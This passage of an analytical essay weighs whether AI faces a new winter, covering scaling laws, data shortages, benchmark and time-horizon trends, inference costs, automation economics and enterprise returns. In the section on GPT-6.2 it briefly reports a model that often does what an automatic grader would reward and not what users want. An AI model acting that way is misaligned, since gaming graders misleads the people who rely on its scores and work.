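| 1992–1994 | Symbolics goes bankrupt, and Franz buys Lucid | Many firms have abandoned expert systems, and "AI" is a bad word in marketing | The Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative end |

The best-known makers of expert-system tools lasted longer than the hardware companies. Carnegie Group, founded by John McDermott, survived until a British firm bought it in 1998. Inference Corporation found a buyer in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019. They never became large businesses, but they could support themselves with income from consulting and from customers who already depended on their software.

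This order doesn't fit Roger Schank's scenario very well, because he had expected disappointed companies to complain before research was cut. DARPA cut AI while many companies were still building expert systems. The known reasons were its own disappointing projects, a tighter budget and a new director who thought little of the field. Early complaints from industry may have influenced the director, since customers are usually disappointed for a while before they cancel anything. But he could have made the same decision even if every expert system in industry had been as profitable as XCON.

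## Whether scaling is yielding less

XCON became harder to improve as it grew. The first claim in the forecast of a new winter is that large language models have reached a similar stage. The claim is correct about one kind of scaling. Making a model larger and training it on more text has always had steeply diminishing returns, which anyone can calculate from formulas AI companies use to plan training runs. But companies have since found other ways to use compute to improve models.

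### The scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. For each token, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

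Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a simple relation between loss and training compute:

*L* = (*K* / *C*)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss on text the model has not seen before. *C* is the compute in petaflop-days (about 8.64 × 10^19 operations each), assuming that researchers divide it in the best way between a larger model and more training. *K* is a constant fitted to the data, about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days. The exponent, 0.050, determines how fast the loss falls.

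Using ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The same research found separate laws for model size and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

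Suppose a training run that costs $1 million gives a loss of 3.00. If cost is proportional to compute, a $10 million run would give 2.67, a $100 million run 2.38, and a $1 billion run 2.12. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.33 for an extra $9 million, while the last lowers it by 0.26 for an extra $900 million. Returns diminish like this even when scaling follows the law perfectly. If scaling stopped working, the loss would be higher than the law predicts.

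Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this in their largest models, but they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that allows for this. They fitted it to more than 400 models:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

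*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.69, is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. The second is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants 406.4 and 410.7 set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents determine how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

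Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. The last three columns come from putting the two models' sizes and amounts of training data into the formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
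| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, and as a result the big models of the next two years were trained on far too little data. Some of the disappointing returns at that time therefore came from dividing compute badly between model size and data.

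The formula also implies how loss falls with compute. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. If this compute, *C*, is divided optimally between model size and data, both extra terms shrink in proportion to *C* raised to the power −(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the extra loss, and about 90 times the compute halves it.

| Compute | Whole loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss above the 1.69 floor, Hoffmann and colleagues |
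|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 70% |
| 100 | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 12% |

The well-known figure of a million times the compute applies only to halving the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Halving the part that a better model can remove would take closer to 90 times the compute. Both figures are approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the second formula and disputed its confidence intervals. If the exponent for compute were 0.18 instead of 0.154, 47 times the compute would be enough.

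### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Training a model like Chinchilla with ten times the compute would lower its loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The loss is an average per token, so even this small improvement compounds over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the better model would give the real text a probability about 1,500 times higher.

The same thing can happen with work that takes many steps. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of steps, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts this error rate by 30%, just as it cuts the extra loss by 30%. Nobody has shown that errors fall at exactly this rate, so the table is only an illustration.

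| Compute | Mistakes per step | Chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 43% |

With each row, the error rate falls by less than it did in the row before, but the chance of success rises by more. A researcher watching the error rate would see diminishing returns, while a customer who needs the whole task done would see a useless product become fairly useful. A customer who needs only one step at a time and checks every answer, however, would gain very little from a fall in the error rate from 2.4% to 1.7%.

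Because the scaling laws predict only how well a model will guess the next word, they don't show whether a larger model will be better at the work customers pay for.

### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula requires data to grow about as fast as the model, but the supply of human writing is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. *AI Scaling Laws Slow as OpenAI Inference Hits $2.3B* (Voss, 2026) mentions 2028 as a possible date but adds little evidence.

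By one estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text that Villalobos estimates is available. Training it would take about 1.75 × 10^28 operations, roughly 900 times the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Text would therefore run out near the bottom of the range of compute that Epoch AI thinks data centers could support by 2030.

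After that, a company could still enlarge the model, but the formula predicts little benefit. At 10 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens, the extra loss would be about 0.05. About 70% of that would come from the limited data, so even an infinitely large model could remove only the other 30%.

Developers can partly offset the shortage of text by reusing good text several times, adding images and video, or having models write new training material. Voss warns that training on such synthetic text may lead to "model collapse", in which biases and hallucinations accumulate. That is a real risk if nobody checks the text, but a program can check a proof or a piece of code before anyone trains on it. The shortage is a strong argument that the method behind GPT-4 will stop yielding gains before 2030, but a weaker argument that all progress will stop by then.

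### The wall of 2024

The first public signs that scaling was yielding less came before developers ran out of training text. In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar problems.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and charged 15 to 30 times as much per token as for its standard model, GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87.3%. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

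GPT-5 also disappointed, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found a better use for its money than another enormous training run on text. This supports critics who say that scaling up training on text had become less attractive, but not those who conclude that AI had stopped improving.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people most responsible for the bet on scaling, told a conference in December 2024 that training on ever more text would end because "we have but one internet". A year later he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of AI, has argued for years that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works.

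Many researchers agree with at least part of this. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), a long-running Stanford study of AI found in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. But the survey asked about AGI, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect models to improve every year until 2030.

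The most explicit claim of a scaling wall is much weaker than these. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against training compute and concluded that scale alone is no longer the path to AGI. However, he anchored the curve to only two models, and any curve of percentage scores has to flatten as it nears 100%. He also used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues, his source for the figure, give it as the exponent for model size. His results are also inconsistent. In one place, ten times the compute adds one or two percentage points, and in another, successive tenfold increases add 12, then 3, then less than 1.

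Even if Shukla's curve were right, the gains could still be valuable. On his figures, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% takes about 5.6 times the compute. He counts this as just five points, but it would halve the number of wrong answers. Shukla himself expects innovation to continue through longer reasoning, better designs and better training after the main run.

### Two more ways to use compute

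After the usual training on text, the models that overtook GPT-4.5 relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program checked their answers. This method requires problems with checkable answers but not solutions written by people, so it partly avoids the shortage of text.

These models also use more compute at inference. They write out long chains of intermediate steps, detect some of their mistakes, and try again. The simplest way to use more compute is to make several attempts and keep the one that passes a test. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). Another 20 raise this to only 98.5%. Without a reliable way to recognize the right answer, the extra attempts may not help.

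So reasoning at inference has diminishing returns as well. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes that the same is true of running many AI agents in parallel. Multiple agents can solve many separate problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, adding agents soon stops helping much with harder problems. He admits there is less experimental data than he would like.

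In 2024, AI companies had barely started on either method. This mattered because a method with poor returns can still bring rapid progress if companies can afford to increase its use a hundredfold. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can multiply that amount by 100 while only roughly doubling the total.

### What the benchmarks show since then

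Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score that has no maximum, so it doesn't level off merely because models approach a perfect score. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Release | Score | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
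| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column depends on which models one chooses. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. By either measure, the index rose faster after the reports that scaling was hitting a wall than before them, and it kept rising even after the disappointing GPT-5.

Results on individual tests show the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The gap between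 those two scores shows that a benchmark result depends partly on the software around the model.

Epoch AI has also cautioned that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly involve programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works best. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though it had too little early data to be sure. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up.

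### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure progress in a more practical unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in five minutes or fail completely.

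METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

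Larger models alone could hardly have produced this gain. In the illustration above, ten times the compute cuts mistakes by 30%, so compute must grow about 90-fold to double the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing. That takes about three years at recent growth rates. If the illustration is even roughly right, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, reasoning at inference and better methods. Critics can therefore be right about scaling on text even if they were wrong about progress over the next two years.

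Models did much worse when METR tested them on work with no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on well-defined tasks therefore doesn't mean that models can do a typical week of office work.

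Naam takes this objection further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

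A constant 33-fold gap would only delay progress on real-world work, by about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best recent evidence for the forecast's first claim, since it concerns work that somebody wanted done.

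This evidence has a serious weakness, which is that employees choose what to hand over, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. As models improve, people give them harder and vaguer work, so success on "16-minute tasks" could stay level while the models get much better. To settle this, staff would have to give each new model the same sample of real tasks.

### Anthropic's internal models

METR had unusual access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and from August to October 2026 it examined the company's training data, compute and test results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It thought that about 80% of the speed-up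 came from using AI in research, but considered this figure very uncertain.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models are the decisive evidence that progress is accelerating. He says that with only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

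Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Even so, if returns were collapsing despite these numbers, Anthropic would have to be badly misleading itself. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident about this.

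### GPT-6.2

OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out in mid-November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's internal test of long office projects, the new Astra gained 6.2 points while producing 22% fewer tokens. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company chose which tests to show.

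Users were less impressed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers saw the models get stuck in loops, stop before finishing a task, and give confusing answers. OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. But on 27 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, still found feedback mostly negative. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and often does what an automatic grader would reward. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do to make the models pleasant to work with.

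Mowshowitz also lists results that count against the idea that the new Astra is good only at code and mathematics. It scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, where the previous record was 20%. On Epoch AI's index, it only equaled Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model.

People complained that GPT-5 was not much more capable than earlier models, whereas they complain that GPT-6.2 is very capable but still hard to use. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to satisfy graders, more of it could keep raising scores while customers notice less and less improvement. These diminishing returns would matter more to a forecast about money than anything in the scaling laws.

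### Whether the gains cost too much

Some skeptics accept the gains but object to how much compute they take. Toby Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts. In one, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score by about 33 points. In the other, a hundredfold increase in compute at inference raised the score by about 60 points, from roughly 20% to 80%. By that comparison, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase at inference would take nearly a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

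So inference is the more effective of the two. But if most of the progress came from longer reasoning, each improvement would make the product more expensive to run.

Epoch AI replies that such costs don't stay high for long. In 2025 it found that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. If a new ability takes 100 times as much inference as an old one, and the cost of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold a year, the new ability will cost as much in two years as the old one does today. GPT-6.2 is consistent with this, since it arrived less than three months after GPT-6 Astra and is apparently more capable at a lower price. Even after costs fall, though, completing a task may still cost more than it is worth.

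Ord's argument is better as a warning about the future. The large gains since 2024 came while reinforcement learning was growing from a small share of training compute. Once it uses half of that compute, a company can't multiply it by 100 again without multiplying the whole training budget by about 50, so a method with poor returns can then grow only as fast as the budget does. Companies don't publish these shares, so outsiders can't say how close this point is, but it could easily come before 2030. AI that speeds up AI research might make up for it, as METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic.

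### What failing returns would look like

One bad release would not be enough to show that scaling is yielding less, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed people and the trend continued. A flat score on a test that models have nearly completed would not be enough either. If progress slowed after companies cut their budgets, that would not show what another round of scaling would have achieved.

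Epoch AI's index is the most convenient measure because it has no ceiling. If the trend of 14 points a year continues from GPT-6 Astra's 167, the best model will score about 195 in September 2028, or 181 at half that pace. Returns to scaling would be failing if the best score were still below 181 by then even though several companies had kept increasing their training compute severalfold each year, and if evaluators with access to unreleased models had found none that were much better.

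## Whether automating work with AI pays

The forecast's second claim is that once firms count everything they spend on having AI do a task, they will find that it costs more than it returns. A model can score higher every year and still be more expensive than paying a person to do the same work.

### A break-even rule

Automating a task pays if

running cost + checking cost + chance of failure × (cost of redoing the task + damage) < cost of a person doing it.

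The cost of running the AI is mostly inference, and the cost of checking its work is mostly a reviewer's time. When the AI fails, a person has to do the task, and the firm may also have other losses, such as a refund or a lost customer.

In two invented cases, a person would charge $100 for a task, the AI costs $5 to run, and a reviewer costs $20. When the AI fails, a person redoes the task. In the first case, the AI succeeds 80% of the time and its failures do no damage. The average cost is 5 + 20 + 0.2 × 100 = $45, so the firm saves $55. In the second case, the AI succeeds only half the time and each failure does $40 of damage. The average cost is 5 + 20 + 0.5 × (100 + 40) = $95, so the firm saves only $5, and it would lose money if reviewing cost $26.

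| Change | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45 | $95 |
| Running cost falls tenfold | $40.50 | $90.50 |
| Reviewing takes half as long | $35 | $85 |
| The AI fails half as often | $35 | $60 |

Cheaper inference helps least in both cases. For work like this, mistakes and the time it takes to find them are a stronger reason to expect automation to disappoint than the price of tokens.

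The rule leaves out the cost of connecting AI to a firm's other systems. If that costs $50,000, the firm needs about 900 tasks to earn it back in the first case and 10,000 in the second. So the same AI system can pay at a large company and lose money at a small one, as was probably true of XCON.

### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

At a Gartner conference in October 2026, the analyst Daryl Plummer told technology executives that token costs were falling rapidly while AI was "inflating the cost of everything else", according to ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (2026). As with Storm's business query, the bill can rise even as the price of each token falls, because newer models use many more tokens.

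In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

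The result for software is weak. On a set of real programming problems, the estimated fall was a factor of 4.7 a year, but the estimate came from only 13 data points. Its 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no fall.

A firm that is happy with last year's quality therefore gets a large discount, while one that always buys the newest model may pay more each year. Suppose a new model costs $50 per task instead of $5 and succeeds 95% of the time. In the first case above, switching to it would raise the average cost from $45 to $75, so the firm should keep the old model. In the second case, switching would lower the average cost from $95 to $77, because the old model failed often and each failure was expensive.

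*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covered the whole market and found a slower fall. Zhu gathered 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models hardly changed in price, but new models offered more capability for about the same money. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price at constant capability did not fall from January to July 2026.

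The two studies disagree partly because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest models at each level of performance, while Zhu averaged across all models on sale. But even the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only about 37% to 57% a year, so the later period is probably another reason for the disagreement. Zhu's figure also has serious limits. It leaves out discounts and gives a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one. Without six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the estimated fall drops to about 29% a year, and the interval around that estimate includes zero.

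The break-even rule requires the price of a finished task, which is harder to find. Zhu published a result on this in August 2026 and withdrew it in November because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of the tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so the data can't be used to test it.

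Agents, which work through a task in many steps, make bills harder to predict. At each step, an agent normally re-reads everything so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step task requires re-reading about 2.5 million tokens and a 100-step task about 9.9 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the re-reading. But vendors charge much less for text a model has recently read. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the bill for programming tasks at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning setting, re-read text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

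On one of those tasks, an agent given the original problem description succeeded 47% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting. It almost always succeeded when the description was better structured, and more reasoning worked about as well. A firm can therefore improve reliability by paying for more tokens or for someone's time to write clear instructions, but the AI bill includes only the tokens.

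Plummer also claimed that one AI project in five succeeds, and that companies now spend 18 times as much on that success as they did two years ago. His colleague Alicia Mullery said in IT Brew's *Few CIOs seeing transformational value from AI investments* (2026) that the average number of AI uses per organization rose by 400% between 2024 and 2025. If companies ran five times as many projects, the same share succeeded, and each success cost 18 times as much, total spending would have risen about 90-fold, which is hard to believe. The figure of 18 therefore deserves little weight.

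### Trials with programmers

Programming should be among the easiest kinds of work to automate profitably, since programmers can test code before they rely on it. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report an early trial in *How much does AI impact development speed?* They gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI features cut the time spent on it by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide.

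METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, then got the opposite result in more realistic conditions. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

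In this kind of trial, the time on a task includes giving instructions, waiting, checking and repairing, so it covers most of what goes into the break-even rule. If a developer costs $100 an hour, a two-hour task that takes 19% longer costs $238 instead of $200, excluding the price of the AI. The gap between believed and measured time savings matters just as much, because many surveys of AI's benefits ask people how much time they think they save.

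The tools in that trial date from the first half of 2025. METR began a follow-up that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, and the interval again included a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

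A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, partly supports METR's suspicion. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. These speedups are modest, but the tasks people most wanted to give to AI may be missing from the data. The trials are good evidence that AI was overrated as a tool for expert programmers in early 2025, but they provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

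Faster programmers can also create more work for their colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its developers a "2x mandate". Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI came to write about 90% of them, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes also took 22% longer from start to finish, after adjusting for size and author.

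If those shares apply to the same baseline as the 3.1-fold growth, about nine times as many changes went through without human review. In the rule's terms, the company held down its checking cost by accepting an unknown amount of future damage. This may be sensible if automated reviewers catch most serious mistakes. But a firm that reported its savings after six months would count the hours it saved on review and leave out any repairs needed later.

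Writing code is also only part of producing software. Suppose it takes 40% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes that part three times as fast. The effort per release falls to 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73% of what it was, so the same staff can make 36% more releases. If AI wrote code instantly but didn't speed up design, testing or the decisions about what to build, they could make only 67% more. And if users don't want the extra software, the firm gains little from releasing it.

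### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that automated too much. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

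The damage term is easy to miss in customer service, because a customer who gives up after a bad answer can look like one whose problem was solved. Suppose a chat costs $5 with a person and $0.50 with AI, and the average customer is worth $200 in future profit. The saving disappears if one chat in 44 drives a customer away. A firm would see the $4.50 saving immediately but might take a year to notice the lost customers.

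But Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. These are the company's own figures, and it had recently listed its shares, so it had a reason to show investors good results. Still, the rehiring is better evidence against replacing all customer service staff with AI than against using AI in customer service.

Other companies seem to have reached a similar compromise. Gartner found that 85% of customer-service leaders were giving human agents more responsibilities, according to destinationCRM's *Service and Support Leaders Expand Human Agent Responsibilities*. Only 31% had laid off workers because of AI or planned to through early 2027, though 63% were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left.

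### What firms report about returns

The claim that 95% of organizations get no return on AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 study by MIT's Project NANDA. The study drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. According to the study, 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

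Critics objected that the 95% includes organizations that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, the success rate is 5/20, or 25%. The sample was also small and not random, and the study counted only marked and lasting effects on productivity or profit, which many pilots had little time to produce. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some interest in concluding that existing tools were inadequate. The study also found that workers at about 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% had bought official subscriptions. Any gains from this personal use would not have counted as a successful project.

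Later surveys are larger, and their results are still fairly discouraging. Gartner surveyed 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives between May and July 2026. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports that only 13% said their enterprise had got significant or transformational value from AI, and that 51% expected AI to raise the total cost of owning their technology. But in another survey, 58% of more than 1,000 business leaders told Gartner (2026) that they saw some positive value. ITPro's *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* describes a third Gartner survey and a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC.

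| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business leaders (Gartner) | Some positive value | 58% |
| Technology executives (Gartner) | Significant or transformational value | 13% |
| Chief executives (PwC) | Lower costs or higher revenue, but not both | About 33% |
| Chief executives (PwC) | Both lower costs and higher revenue | 12.5% |
| Chief executives (PwC) | No significant financial benefit | 56% |
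| Organizations (Gartner) | The cost savings they wanted | 3% |

These results are consistent. Many firms get something from AI, few get a lot, and almost none save as much as they hoped. The 3% leaves out firms that saved money but missed their target, so a company that wanted to cut costs by 30% and managed 15% would count as a failure. A firm could be included in the 58% because of a single useful chatbot.

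Time savings often don't produce a financial return. A year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner Symposium 2025* (2025), another Gartner analyst said that finance chiefs reported productivity gains at 74% of organizations but a real return on investment at only 11%. If an accountant finishes her reports four hours earlier each week, the firm still pays her the same salary. It gains financially only if it eventually needs fewer accountants or she uses the time for something valuable. A Gartner study cited by ITPro found that only 21% of the time AI freed up went to more innovative work.

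Some of these answers are also guesses, because a manager who doesn't know what AI cost can't know the return on it. Gartner found that about 11% of organizations did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025.

AI can be a good investment even if only one project in five succeeds. Suppose a pilot costs $200,000, a full project including its pilot costs $1 million, and a success is worth $3 million. A firm that completes all five projects spends $5 million and loses $2 million, while one that stops the four failures after the pilot spends $1.8 million and gains $1.2 million. Yet only 31% of the CIOs had guidelines for stopping a pilot, and only 17% had them for abandoning a low-value project already in use. Firms with such guidelines were more than twice as likely to be among the best performers, although well-run companies probably do many other things better.

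### Why customers keep buying

Companies are raising their AI budgets even though many struggle to show returns. IT-Online's *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (2026) reports on an August 2026 Gartner survey of 150 finance executives, which found that 92% of organizations were increasing their AI budgets. Among chief executives, 44% told Gartner that they struggled to show financial returns from AI, but 75% planned to invest more in technology. In another Gartner survey, 71% of organizations expected to deploy AI agents within 12 months.

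AI companies' fast-growing revenue is further evidence that customers expect to benefit. Individual subscriptions are particularly good evidence because most monthly subscribers can cancel at any time. For large companies, a renewal is better evidence of actual benefit than a first contract, which shows only what the buyer hoped for. AI companies rarely publish renewal rates in enough detail to show whether customers keep paying the same price after a year of use.

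But some buyers haven't calculated whether AI will pay for itself. Mullery told IT Brew that many executive teams suffer from a fear of missing out. Governments funded AI for a similar reason in the early 1980s, when they feared competition from Japan. Spending driven by fear of competitors can grow for years without a return and then stop quickly, so rising budgets are weaker evidence of value than they seem.

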